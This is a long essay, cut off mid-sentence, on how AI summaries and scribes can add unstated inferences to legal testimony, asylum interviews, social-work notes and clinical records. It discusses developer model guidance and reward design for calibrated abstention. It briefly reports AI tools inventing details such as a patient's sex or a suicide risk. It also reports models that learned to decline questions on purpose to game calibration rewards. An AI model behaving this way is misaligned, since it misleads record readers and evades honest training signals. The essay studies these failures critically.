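At a bankruptcy hearing in June 1966, a lawyer asked the film producer Samuel Bronston, who was under oath, whether he had any Swiss bank accounts. Bronston said no. The lawyer asked if he had ever had one. "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich," Bronston replied, and the lawyer moved on. Both answers were true, but Bronston had previously held a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years and had written cheques on it totalling more than $180,000.

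A jury convicted Bronston of perjury and a divided appeal court upheld the conviction, but the US Supreme Court unanimously overturned it in *Bronston v. United States* (1973). The judges accepted that his second answer implied he had never had a personal account, and that people might reasonably take it that way in casual conversation. But the perjury statute applies to a witness who "states" something he does not believe, and they declined to extend it to a witness who only implies such a thing. They said the lawyer should have noticed that Bronston hadn't answered the question, and asked again.

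The Court explained the implication in a footnote, much as Grice would have. The answer about the company's account is relevant to the lawyer's question only if it contains an "unspoken denial" of a personal account.

The judges could work all this out because they had the exact words. Suppose they had seen only an AI assistant's summary, which might have described the exchange in any of these ways.

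| Summary | Is it true to what he said? | What a later reader would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| "Asked if he had ever had a Swiss account, he said the company had had one in Zurich for about six months" | Yes | He did not answer for himself |
| "He denied ever having had a Swiss account" | No | He lied under oath, once the Geneva account came to light |
| "He said he had no Swiss account, though the company had once had one" | Yes | He had probably never had one |
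| "He did not say whether he had ever had a personal account" | Yes | Somebody should ask him again |

The second summary turns a lawful answer into an apparent crime. It would also arguably count as a reasonable inference on Abridge's support scale, since Bronston very likely wanted the lawyer to hear a denial. A doctor can check an inference of "diabetes" by finding out whether the patient has it. But a record of testimony is about what the witness said, so no fact about his bank accounts could make "he denied it" true. The word "denied" also hides the mismatch between question and answer that should have prompted a follow-up.

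The third summary misleads even though it contains only things Bronston said, because it joins two answers and drops the question between them. Another footnote in the opinion helps explain why literal truth isn't enough. The law of fraud punishes people who create a false impression out of true statements because they choose and arrange the statements themselves, whereas in court the lawyers largely control what a witness discloses. The writer of a summary also chooses and arranges statements, so it makes sense to hold the summary to a higher standard than the witness.

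### The English rule on a witness's own words

Solicitors usually prepare witnesses' written statements in English civil cases. The general rule is that a statement should be in the witness's own words if practicable. Practice Direction 57AC, published by the Ministry of Justice, sets stricter rules for trial statements in the Business and Property Courts signed on or after 6 April 2021. The change came because lawyers had been rewriting witnesses' accounts. According to TLT's *The future of witness statements in the Business and Property Courts*, a working group reported in 2019 that statements in commercial cases usually came from "the polishing of numerous drafts and iterations" and ended up far from the witness's own words.

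A solicitor may still draft the statement, but it may contain only what is in the record or notes of the interview. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Witness evidence reforms*, if the draft has a gap, the solicitor asks a question that doesn't suggest an answer, and the witness replies in their own words. The solicitor may not propose content for the witness to approve, amend or reject.

A clinical scribe that writes "diabetes" for the doctor to accept or delete breaks this rule. The bracketed blanks in Axon's police reports come closer to following it, provided that the label on the blank doesn't presuppose an answer. There is some reason to be stricter with witnesses than with doctors. A doctor can test an inferred diagnosis against medical knowledge and the patient's results, while a witness often has only memory to check a statement against. Spearing and colleagues found that a faulty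 AI-written report can make memory worse.

The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), an interim report from the body that advises on civil justice in England and Wales, considered how these rules apply to AI. It found no problem with software that only transcribes. Using AI to improve the grammar or phrasing of what the witness said would appear to go beyond what Practice Direction 57AC permits, even though a solicitor might make similar improvements by hand.

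Rephrasing can add content. If a witness says "I think it was about nine" and the software writes "at approximately 9 p.m.", it has removed the witness's doubt and added that it was evening. The Council also pointed out that unless someone has to keep the interview notes or audio, a statement prepared with AI could mislead without anyone being able to tell.

### Statements that went through a chatbot

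*Godwin v Godwin* (2026), a case the law firm CMS describes, shows the difficulty. Two brothers disagreed about their father's burial. One of them and his former wife gave statements that acknowledged limited help from a "digital assistant" with grammar, spelling and presentation. The assistant was ChatGPT, and both insisted that it had not added, removed or rearranged any words in their first drafts.

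They may have been telling the truth, but the court did not have their first drafts to compare with the final statements. The judge could not even rule out that ChatGPT had supplied the phrase "digital assistant", which he found an odd name for it. He therefore decided to treat their evidence with caution, and two people lost some credibility even though their statements may have contained no inference at all. California's requirement that police keep the AI's first draft wouldn't have helped them, because the missing drafts were the ones they had written themselves.

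*R v Gibson* (2026) was a much worse case. A police officer gave Microsoft Copilot the transcript of a victim's interview and asked for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible". In England, these statements tell the court how a crime has affected the victim. Dolan and Hill (2026), in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*, report that the officer also quoted the sentencing guideline, asked for a statement that would put the offence in the higher category of harm, and said the goal was the highest possible sentence.

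The statement drew on what the victim had said, but the Court of Appeal thought it read like advocacy. The sentencing judge had noticed this too and relied only on a few facts she had given in the interview, including that the attacker wore a balaclava and that she feared he meant to kill her. The Court of Appeal therefore found that the statement had not lengthened the 44-month sentence. It called the officer's conduct "deplorable" and said that no one in a criminal case should ever rely on a statement prepared this way.

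A reviewer who checked the statement claim by claim against the transcript might have passed much of it, because the officer's instructions also affected emphasis and tone, which the support scale doesn't measure. The officer was also asking the software to elaborate on someone else's account, in this case a victim's fear, whereas a doctor who asks for a fuller assessment wants it to elaborate on the doctor's own thinking.

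Dolan and Hill point out that police officers have always written statements for witnesses, and that lawyers may properly suggest topics a draft has missed. They blame the officer's purpose and treat Copilot as only the means. That seems right in this case, but ordinary instructions can have a milder version of the same effect. Someone who asks for a "clear and persuasive" statement is also telling the software to resolve doubts in one direction.

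Recording a witness's account before they use AI limits the damage AI can do to their evidence. In a rape trial at Lewes Crown Court, the complainant's phone contained an AI-assisted summary of their memories and a mock cross-examination with suggested answers. The trial judge treated this as coaching and stopped the case. Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses’ use of AI* (2026) reports that the Court of Appeal reversed the decision, partly because the complainant had given police a recorded interview long before using AI. The jury could also see the AI documents and judge the complainant's answers in cross-examination against them. The court still said all witnesses should be firmly discouraged from preparing with AI.

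### From a February proposal to an October recommendation

The Civil Justice Council's interim proposals, published on 17 February 2026, would require lawyers to declare that AI had not generated the content of trial statements, including by "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing the witness's evidence". Other statements and legal arguments would need only the name of the lawyer who took responsibility for them.

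The final report came out at the end of October, with 15 recommendations. The most relevant one here would require witnesses of fact to declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substantive content of their statements. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026) quotes the working group's explanation that it was concerned with the result of using AI, not with the use itself or the tool. Carolino writes in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (2026) that the declaration would not bar any particular tool. Expert witnesses could use AI for substantive content if they gave enough detail for the other side to test it.

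None of this is a rule yet, but the Council has asked the Civil Procedure Rule Committee to draft a new practice direction. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*, the working group rejected a general duty on lawyers to declare their use of AI or name their tools.

The Law Society and the Bar Council, which represent solicitors and barristers, supported a declaration for witness statements. According to CMS, the Bar Council argued that many tools enhance text or make suggestions, so a witness could end up with conclusions they might not have reached alone. Respondents to the consultation also worried that AI could reshape evidence in ways that are hard to notice.

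The working group itself acknowledged in July that many of these concerns were not new. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI* reports that the group asked whether statements of truth, disclosure and cross-examination might already be enough. Lawyers polished statements long before chatbots existed, and a witness can be questioned in court about any sentence. However, cross-examination works less well on an inference the witness has come to believe, because the witness will defend it sincerely.

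The vagueness of "influenced" is a more practical problem. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports that lawyers worry even routine preparation and research could count as influence. If a solicitor uses AI to find emails to ask a witness about, the AI has influenced what the statement covers, though it may not have changed any of the answers. The October version also requires the witness, rather than the lawyer, to make the declaration. The witness knows best whether the words are their own, but may not know what software the solicitor used.

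A strict rule disadvantages people without lawyers, although the working group left them for urgent separate study. CMS describes a small claim over a freelancer's unpaid fees in which Garfield AI, a regulated law firm that works mainly through AI, prepared the witness statements and won at trial in May 2026. The requirements for statements are much looser in small claims. A freelancer who is owed a few thousand pounds may have no realistic alternative to using AI, and the dispute may depend more on invoices than on anyone's exact words.

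### Summaries of asylum interviews

An asylum applicant's account often has few documents to support it. In Britain, a Home Office official reads the transcript of the applicant's interview and decides whether to grant protection. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers a tool that uses a large language model to summarise these transcripts, and another that searches policy information about applicants' countries. The pilots ran between May and December 2024.

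Officials logged information on each case they handled, 334 with summaries and 95 without, according to a government answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. Technical specialists checked every summary for accuracy before use. Officials with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%, according to *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Norris, 2026). That implies reviews took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one.

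SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system* reports that nearly one in ten AI summaries had to be withdrawn because they were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript. An inaccurate summary can misstate a person's claim, whereas one without references may be correct but slow to check. A single figure for both faults doesn't show how often the tool invented something or distinguish invention from an inference that went too far.

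The saving is also less certain than it looks. It is a saving in officials' time, so it presumably leaves out the hours specialists spent checking the summaries. Those checks also kept faulty summaries away from the officials, who in ordinary use would have to find the errors themselves. An official who read the whole transcript as carefully as before, plus the summary, would normally take longer, so the saving must come from reading the transcript faster, using the references to find passages more easily, or skipping some of it.

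In November 2025, Norris told Parliament that a full roll-out of the tool would follow in the new year. The government presents the tool as an aid, and Norris said in April 2026 that officials cannot use it to decide a claim. A legal opinion described by EIN puts more weight on the fact that the tool creates new text for the official to consider, whereas an index would only organise the existing text. Both points can be true, because an official can decide a claim personally and still base the decision on a sentence the applicant never said.

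In an invented example, an applicant tells the interviewer, through an interpreter, "They came to my uncle's house, and after that I did not sleep at home." The summary reads "The applicant went into hiding after police raided his uncle's house." At his appeal he explains that "they" were a militia. An official who compares his evidence with the summary may conclude that he is lying, although he never mentioned police. The wrong inference may also affect how the official reads everything else he said.

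The applicant also has little chance to correct the summary, since SOAS reports that the Home Office doesn't tell people when it uses these tools in their cases. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026), a briefing from a digital rights organisation, calls for independent review of published findings and thorough guidance for officials. Showing applicants the summary before a decision would be a more direct remedy, because they know who "they" refers to in their own accounts.

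### Social workers' notes

A social worker's note may influence whether a family gets help or a child stays at home. The social worker signs it, but much of it reports what someone else said, often a child or a person in crisis. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed social workers in England and Scotland for a 2026 study of AI transcription in social work. One described a summary that indicated suicidal thoughts, although the client had not talked about suicide. In another case, a child described fights between parents, and the software produced nonsense about fish fingers, flies and trees.

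The nonsense is the less dangerous error as long as someone reads the note, but the child's account may be lost. The false report of suicidal thoughts looks like something a social worker would write. It could lead to an unnecessary intervention, and later readers might treat it as part of the client's history. The software may have made it up or inferred it from some expression of despair. The difference would matter to a developer fixing the software, but the client would have a false entry in their record either way.

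Social workers also valued the tools for saving time on paperwork and making it easier to pay attention to clients. That attention can improve accuracy, because someone who isn't busy writing can notice that a client has gone quiet and ask why. Interviews can't establish how common the errors or the benefits are, but they show that the same tool that may help a social worker listen may also misreport what the client said.

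### When the literal words do the speaker an injustice

Many people don't say what they mean even when it matters, though the case for a literal record assumes they do. The US Supreme Court has noted that even the most earnest witnesses sometimes fail to answer the question, because they may misunderstand it or, out of caution or fear, read too much or too little into it. An asylum applicant questioned about torture has more reason than most to be cautious and afraid.

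Suppose an official asks a man seeking asylum whether the police beat him, and he replies, "They took me downstairs. I could not walk for a week." Almost anyone would understand that as a yes. A summary that listed only explicit claims might leave out the beating. An official might then write that he "did not report being beaten", and he could lose his claim because he could not bring himself to use the word.

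But "did not report being beaten" is also an inference, drawn from the absence of a word. A strict standard must exclude negative inferences like this as well as positive ones, or it will systematically favour disbelief. An accurate summary would give the question and the whole answer, in only a few more words than either inference: "Asked whether police beat him, he said that they took him downstairs and that he could not walk for a week." The official can then draw the obvious conclusion and take responsibility for it.

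Quotation works less well through an interpreter, because the English words are the interpreter's. If an applicant's language has one word for both "arrested" and "taken away", the interpreter chooses between them, and the transcript doesn't show which the applicant meant. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) argues that summarising interviews with people whose first language isn't English adds risks of inaccuracy and misinterpretation. Those risks apply as much to literal summaries as to inference, since a faithful summary of a poor translation repeats its errors. But a model that infers from the translation has no better access to the original, and it may draw a confident conclusion from the interpreter's choice of word.

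When a witness doesn't speak English, English civil procedure keeps both the original statement and its translation. The witness makes the statement in their own language, and the translator certifies the translation. The Civil Justice Council's interim report considered allowing machine translation if the party named the tool, because the other side could check the result against the original. If an asylum interview was recorded, the summary could likewise link a disputed phrase to the audio so that another interpreter could listen to it.

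A distressed client who tells a social worker "I can't do this any more" may mean the paperwork, her marriage or her life. The social worker has a duty to consider suicide, and a literal note that never mentions it could be a serious failure. The note can record the concern without attributing suicidal thoughts to her: "She said, 'I can't do this any more.' I was worried about suicide and asked her; she said she meant the marriage." Software can take her words from the recording, but the worry is the social worker's judgement, and software shouldn't add it if the social worker didn't have it.

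The interviewer has to ask for clarification during the conversation, as the Supreme Court expected of Bronston's questioner. An assistant listening live could prompt the interviewer to ask who "they" were, but one summarising the transcript weeks later can only note that the applicant didn't say. Asking also has risks, because a person may have to relive an assault to clarify a pronoun, and a tired or frightened person may agree with whatever a leading question suggests. If a detail won't affect the decision, leaving it ambiguous in the record would be kinder.

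## What AI developers tell their models about unstated intent

Hospitals and courts can set rules for their own records, but much drafting software runs on a general-purpose language model whose developer has already decided how it should respond when people leave things unsaid. Two developers have published unusually detailed accounts of those decisions.

Anthropic wrote *Claude's Constitution* mainly for its model, Claude, to read. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, dates its release to 21 January 2026 and reports that Anthropic uses it directly in training. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's GPT models should behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the version of 29 October 2026 is organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and honesty. The version OpenAI (2025)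 published on 27 October 2025 has detailed examples of when a model should guess and when it should ask. OpenAI has since reworded many passages, but the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so the 2025 examples are still a fair guide to OpenAI's thinking. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe.

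Suppose a doctor gives one of these models the recording of the metformin review and types, "Write up this consultation for the file." The recording contains the drug, the dose and the plan to keep checking HbA1c, but nobody names a diagnosis.

### What the doctor wants

Anthropic asks Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to attend to the goals and unstated standards behind them. If a doctor asks Claude to write up a visit, a word-for-word transcript would be too literal, and a note that includes a referral the doctor never made would be too liberal. The doctor also expects the note to be accurate, in the usual format and short enough to read, even without asking for this.

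OpenAI's 2025 Spec similarly tells the model to consider the intent and context of an instruction as well as its wording, using background knowledge and the user's history, but never to pursue goals that the instructions neither state nor logically require. The 2026 version, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, warns that a model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases its users did not anticipate, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgement with its own.

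In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI argues that models need to understand people's intentions so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. It expects this skill to matter more as models improve.

All of this guidance helps a model decide what kind of document to write. It supports using the SOAP format, leaving out small talk and writing "HbA1c" where the doctor said "your sugar test", but it doesn't help the model find out what disease the patient has.

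### What the people in the recording meant

A model can have clear evidence that the doctor wants a diagnosis in the note without having enough evidence to determine what the diagnosis is. The request and what doctors usually want from a note show that one is wanted, but the evidence for the diagnosis itself is the talk of metformin and HbA1c, and perhaps the patient's file. Being good at interpreting requests therefore doesn't justify filling in the facts. It may even make unsupported diagnoses more likely, because a model that recognises that a complete note has an assessment has more reason to produce one.

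A misjudged diagnosis is also harder for the doctor to notice than a misjudged request. If the model misjudges the request and writes four pages, the doctor sees the problem immediately, but a note with a misjudged diagnosis still looks exactly as the doctor wanted.

OpenAI's 2025 Spec comes close to this distinction in its list of risks. It separates "misaligned goals", which include misunderstanding the task, from "execution errors", where the model understands the task but gets something wrong, such as a drug dose or a fact about a person. A well-organised note that wrongly lists diabetes contains an execution error. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 version combines the two as failures originating with GPT, and he would have kept them separate. The older division is more useful for record-writing because a developer could reduce misunderstandings of the task without making the facts in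 the notes more reliable.

Several of the 2025 examples show the difference. When a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should assume Rochester, New York, and offer to help if the user meant another one. This is a guess about the request, and the user can easily correct it. But when a user uploads a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for, the model should ask for the drug's name. OpenAI counts "It looks like ibuprofen" as a violation. If a user asks what to say to "my nurse", OpenAI also counts calling the nurse "her" as a violation. *One note in three* describes a similar mistake, in which some scribes invented a patient's sex.

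These examples suggest that OpenAI wants more caution about inferring facts than about inferring wishes, although it doesn't state this as a general rule. They don't settle the metformin case, because metformin and HbA1c together are much better evidence of diabetes than a blurred label is of ibuprofen.

The 2026 Spec has several new pages on using what the model knows about a user, and Mowshowitz summarises part of the advice as integrating such information "silently or naturally" when possible. That makes sense for preferences, such as a doctor's liking for short sentences, but it would be a bad way to handle facts from a patient's file. If the model silently copies "type 2 diabetes" from an old entry, a later reader will think the doctor confirmed it at this visit. Silent copying could have given the London man with the false diagnosis a second entry that seemed to support the first.

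The distinction is less clear when the user is also one of the speakers. The doctor who types the request is the same person who continued the metformin, so the assistant can ask the doctor why. In the other cases, asking the user can't settle what was meant. Ruth can tell an assistant how she likes her minutes, but not what Dev meant by his silence, and a Home Office official can't tell it who "they" were in an asylum applicant's story.

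The 2025 Spec also limits what the people in a recording can tell the model to do. It ranks instructions by who gives them, and material a user supplies for the model to work on, including audio, has no authority unless someone higher in the ranking grants it. If a patient says "don't write that down", the model should treat this as something the patient said and leave the decision to the doctor. If the doctor says on the recording "put that down as diabetes", the request to write up the consultation presumably gives those words some authority, though OpenAI doesn't discuss this case.

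### Supplying, marking or asking

Neither document has a rule for clinical notes, but passages in each support different drafts.

| Draft | In Anthropic's constitution | In OpenAI's 2025 Spec |
|---|---|---|
| "Type 2 diabetes. Continue metformin" | For: a good note meets standards the doctor didn't state. Against: it sounds more certain than the evidence allows | For: the model should use background knowledge. Against: it should avoid unnecessary assumptions |
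| "Continue metformin (presumably diabetes)" | For: confidence should match the evidence | For: the model should state its assumptions and its uncertainty |
| "Continue metformin" | For: it adds nothing to what people said. Against: it may read the request too literally | For: a model that transforms a text should change only what someone asked it to change |
| "What is the metformin for?" | For: the doctor decides what the note says | For: a wrong assumption may cost more than a question. Against: trivial questions waste the user's time |

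The rule about transforming a text looks like the strictest of these. If a doctor asks for a transcript in Spanish or with the spelling corrected, adding "diabetes" would clearly break the rule. But writing a consultation note involves selecting and reordering what was said and putting it into medical terms, so the note is arguably a new document. Augnito would say that writing a note is supposed to involve interpretation. An English solicitor who drafts a witness statement has to stay much closer to what the witness said. OpenAI's rule doesn't specify which approach "write up" calls for, so a model that has to guess could reasonably choose differently for a clinic and for a court.

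OpenAI gives its model more guidance on when to ask. The model should weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the inconvenience of a question, and look for the answer in the context or a trusted source before asking the user. If it has access to the patient's file, it should look there first. If the file doesn't explain the metformin, the guidance favours asking, because a wrong guess could affect the patient's treatment and a question would take the doctor a few seconds. OpenAI also wants the model to keep working while it waits, where feasible, so the doctor could receive a complete draft with one question beside it.

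Sometimes nobody is there to answer a question, because the model's output goes straight into another program. In another 2025 example, a developer asks for code in a different programming language and wants only valid code back. The model has to assume something about where the code will run, and it should state that assumption in a code comment. The equivalent in a note is a bracket such as "[reason for metformin not stated]". Unlike a comment, which the computer ignores when it runs the code, a bracket becomes part of the record unless someone removes it.

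The 2026 Spec is clearer about plans. A model that can predict what a user might want on reflection may raise the matter, but it should not treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" (quoted by Mowshowitz) as a decision already made. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user may regret sending. The same principle would exclude the endoscopy from Augnito's stomach-pain note, though the model could have suggested one to the doctor.

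### How sure is sure enough?

In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI ranks answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking doesn't settle whether to write "diabetes" or "presumably diabetes", because OpenAI doesn't specify how much worse each outcome is than the one before.

Hedging a diagnosis does slight harm if the diagnosis is right and reduces the harm if it is wrong. If an unhedged error does *k* times as much harm as a needless hedge, stating the diagnosis plainly is better only when the probability that it is right exceeds *k*/(*k* + 1). That threshold is 50% if the two harms are equal and 95% if the unhedged error does 19 times as much harm.

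A low threshold may be fine for a trivia question, but an unhedged error in a medical record can lead to the wrong treatment years later, so *k* should be large. On the figures available, the probability of an ulcer in the stomach-pain note was at most about 47%, which falls below even the lowest of these thresholds. Inferring diabetes in a seventy-year-old man who takes metformin might pass a high one.

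OpenAI gives some guidance on the size of *k* by asking its models to express doubt more explicitly where a mistake could cause serious harm. It also prefers ordinary phrases such as "I think" to percentages. It recommends approximate terms or ranges for uncertain numbers, but in the stomach-pain note "about 15 pack-years" would have been as baseless as "15 pack-year history".

### Whose statement is the draft?

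Anthropic applies its honesty rules to sincere assertions, meaning Claude's own claims that something is true. Claude isn't lying when it argues one side of a debate or plays a character at a user's request, because both of them understand what it is doing. A clinical draft could seem to belong in the same category, because it is written in the doctor's voice and the doctor will be the one who asserts it.

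But the note involves two assertions. By signing it, the doctor tells later readers that the patient has diabetes. Before that, the model presents the text to the doctor as a write-up of the consultation, and the doctor relies on it as one. The model makes that assertion itself, and nobody has agreed to treat it as an exercise, as a person does when requesting a one-sided essay. A doctor who requests a note doesn't expect it to contain invented findings.

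OpenAI uses a similar test. The 2025 Spec lets a model make up government statistics for a satirical article, because the user would not reasonably expect them to be true.

Anthropic also tells Claude not to create false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. The summary "He said he had no Swiss account, though the company had once had one" would break this rule if Claude chose the wording to mislead. If Claude merely joined Bronston's two answers to save space, the reader would get the same wrong idea, but Claude would not have deceived anyone. Preventing that mistake requires careful work, which a rule against lying does not ensure.

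A model can tell the doctor what it inferred without putting anything unusual in the note. OpenAI wants its models to be forthright about their confidence and actions, especially where a reasonable user might find them surprising or consequential. When there is a lot to disclose, the model should summarise the main points first and offer the details on request. Above the draft, it could write, "Nobody named a diagnosis. I put type 2 diabetes because of the metformin and HbA1c." The doctor would then know what to check. But when the doctor copies the note into the file, that message is left out.

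### What later readers are owed

The next doctor is a third party who will probably never see the conversation between the model and the person who signed the record. Both companies give third parties some protection. Anthropic expects Claude not to deceive them on behalf of the person it is working for. Under the 2025 Spec, the model should by default not mislead "the user, developer, or third parties".

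Both rules deal mainly with deliberate deception. A model that sincerely but wrongly concludes that a patient taking metformin has diabetes has not lied to the next doctor. Following the guidance on uncertainty would have prevented this mistake, but OpenAI wrote that guidance mostly with the user in mind. Its rule of thumb is that a model should express doubt when doing so would or should change what the user does. The doctor who signs the note may already know why the patient takes metformin, in which case a hedge would only matter to a colleague who has nothing but the note. A model that writes records should apply the rule of thumb to whoever will act on them.

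The 2026 Spec has a better basis for this. One of its five values is care, which Newsroom America describes as attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following professional norms and doing work that people can rely on. Later readers are clearly among the people affected. Professional norms are less help because the professions disagree. Many doctors record working diagnoses they never said aloud, while medical coders are not allowed to infer a diagnosis.

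Companies that build scribes can also change these defaults. Under the 2025 Spec, only an explicit instruction can override the rule against misleading people, but context can also override the guidelines on expressing uncertainty and asking questions. If a doctor's old notes never contain a hedge, the model might leave hedges out of new notes without being told to. This matters for the metformin note, where the advice on uncertainty is a more important protection than the rule against misleading people.

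OpenAI also ranks instructions from the company that builds a product above those from the person who uses it. If the company tells the model to complete every assessment and a doctor tells it to leave unstated diagnoses blank, the model should follow the company, even though the doctor is responsible for the note. OpenAI's usage policies may still forbid the company to mislead people with the model's output, but that rule applies to the company, and the doctor can't enforce it during an appointment.

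### Whether models behave this way

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presented OpenAI's general test of how well models follow the Spec, before the October rewrite. The Spec covers topics from conflicting instructions to tone, so a model could score well overall even if it always, or never, wrote "diabetes" in the metformin case.

The studies of scribes and meeting assistants measured behaviour closer to this request, but their results reflect whole products or particular set-ups. *One note in three* doesn't show whether a scribe invented a patient's sex because of the underlying model or because the company had told it to fill in every field. To find out, researchers would have to give the bare model the same recordings and only the doctor's request.

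They would also need recordings in which the right answer is in dispute. Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples in the 2026 Spec because the considerations in them all favour the same answer, so readers and models don't learn what to do when considerations conflict. The metformin note is the harder kind of case, because writing "diabetes" may make the note more useful, but asking first would help keep it accurate.

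## Training and testing a model to follow a chosen rule

An instruction to infer carefully is too vague to train a model on, because training needs a score for every draft. A rule precise enough to score needs four quantities. Let *p* be the probability that an inference such as "diabetes" is right, *B* the benefit to later readers if it is right, *C* the harm if it is wrong and stays in the record, and *r* the chance that the signer catches it when it is wrong. On average, stating the inference without a mark is worth

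*pB* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*C*.

Leaving it out is worth 0, so *B* has to include whatever trouble the gap would have caused.

Suppose, for illustration, that the inference is 95% likely to be right, the benefit is 1, the harm is 30, and signers catch a fifth of wrong inferences. A plain statement is then worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 0.8 × 30, or −0.25, so it does more harm than good. If a mark raises the signer's chance of catching an error to 0.8, and we subtract 0.1 for the attention it takes, a marked statement is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 30 − 0.1, or 0.55, which makes marking the best of the three options.

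With every value except *p* unchanged, the software should leave an inference out if it is less than about 87% likely to be right, mark it between 87% and 99.4%, and state it plainly only above that. Asking the doctor is worth 1 minus the penalty for asking, assuming the doctor answers correctly. This is better than marking the inference if the penalty is less than 0.45.

*r* is the least certain of these numbers. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites an experiment in which doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught a quarter to a third of the planted errors. Even if signers catch a third, stating the inference plainly is worth −0.05, slightly worse than leaving it out. Published figures for other tasks go as high as 92%, and signers that careful would hardly need marks. If signers catch fewer than about 43% of wrong inferences even when they are marked, leaving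 the inference out is better than marking it.

A developer can turn the illustration into scores for training.

| In the draft | Score if the inference is right | Score if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stated plainly | 1 | −24 |
| Marked | 0.9 | −6.1 |
| Left out | 0 | 0 |

To use these scores, the developer has to know whether each inference was right, and the transcript isn't enough to tell. The developer could ask the doctor, or check the inference against a reliable diagnosis in the patient's file, as long as the model did not see the file while writing.

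### Scores that teach guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A model that is 10% sure of an answer gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by admitting that it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this scoring is a large part of why models still make things up after training meant to stop them. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

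Such tests also give no credit to answers that "express uncertainty, omit dubious details, or request clarification". In a clinical note, an AI could do the same by marking "diabetes" as uncertain, leaving it out or asking about it, instead of writing it as a fact. A developer who picks the model with the best test scores may therefore pick the one least likely to do any of these. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for one researcher's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

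To fix this, they propose stating the penalty in the test's instructions. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and it loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. At a threshold of 50% a mistake loses one point, and at 90% it loses nine. As in the earlier calculation about hedging, a plain answer then raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above the threshold. The penalty of 24 in the table above corresponds to a threshold of 96%.

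Kalai and colleagues think the ideal penalty would reflect the real harm of a mistake, but they call this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. That objection is fair for a general test, but a scribe has one application and one kind of user, so a hospital could at least treat a wrong allergy as far more harmful than a wrong brand name. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) have since argued against accuracy-based scoring in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in Nature.

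The theory fits records imperfectly. It deals mainly with single questions that have one right answer, and it sorts responses into correct, incorrect and "I don't know", with no category for a hedged answer such as "presumably diabetes". It also leaves out errors that nobody can judge from the prompt and the response alone, such as a wrong reason for the metformin.

### Can a model obey a threshold?

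An early attempt to train one model to follow any threshold the user sets did not work. The model behaved almost identically at every threshold. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced the failure to how the training scales scores. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's outputs, and the training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The common method they examined has the model answer each question several times, compares each answer's score with the group's average, and divides the difference by the spread of scores in the group. When a group contains only right and wrong answers, that division cancels the size of the penalty for a mistake, so a mistake counts no more at a 90% threshold than at a 50% one.

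He and his colleagues removed the division. They also scaled down the scores at high thresholds, because very large penalties made the training unstable. As the threshold rose from 10% to 90%, their smaller model became more cautious, going from declining about 19% of questions to declining about 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still well short of the 90% it was told to reach.

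The questions came from eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. None required the model to judge what a speaker meant, and the model could only answer or decline. The highest threshold in training was 90%, below the 96% implied by the illustrative penalty for a plain diagnosis. Still, a scribe that responded to a threshold setting could use a high one for diagnoses and a low one for harmless wording, without a separate model for each.

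Rewarding caution has its own problems. *CalibraRL* (2026), a paper on answering questions from retrieved documents, reports that a model was often wrong while more than 80% confident. When a model declined to answer a question but answered it correctly on other attempts, the paper treated this as a sign that the refusal was unnecessary. A scribe could make both kinds of mistake, recording a poorly supported diagnosis and omitting a well-supported one.

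Models can also exploit a badly designed reward for caution. Some rewards are meant to make a model's stated confidence match its accuracy, but they can give a good score to a wrong answer stated with low confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes experiments in which models trained on some of these rewards learned to decline questions as a way of being wrong on purpose. A scribe rewarded only for marking its confidence accurately could similarly fill a note with poor guesses and mark them all as doubtful. The reward therefore also has to count how useful the note is.

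### Rewarding a note claim by claim

A clinical note contains dozens of statements, so marking the whole note right or wrong would teach a model very little. Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025) scored each statement separately in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*. They work at Oracle Health AI, part of a company that sells medical record software.

GPT-4o first read each conversation and listed the facts in it. The model in training, Llama-3.1-8B, then wrote three SOAP notes for that conversation, and GPT-4o split each of them into individual claims. Two measures came out of this:

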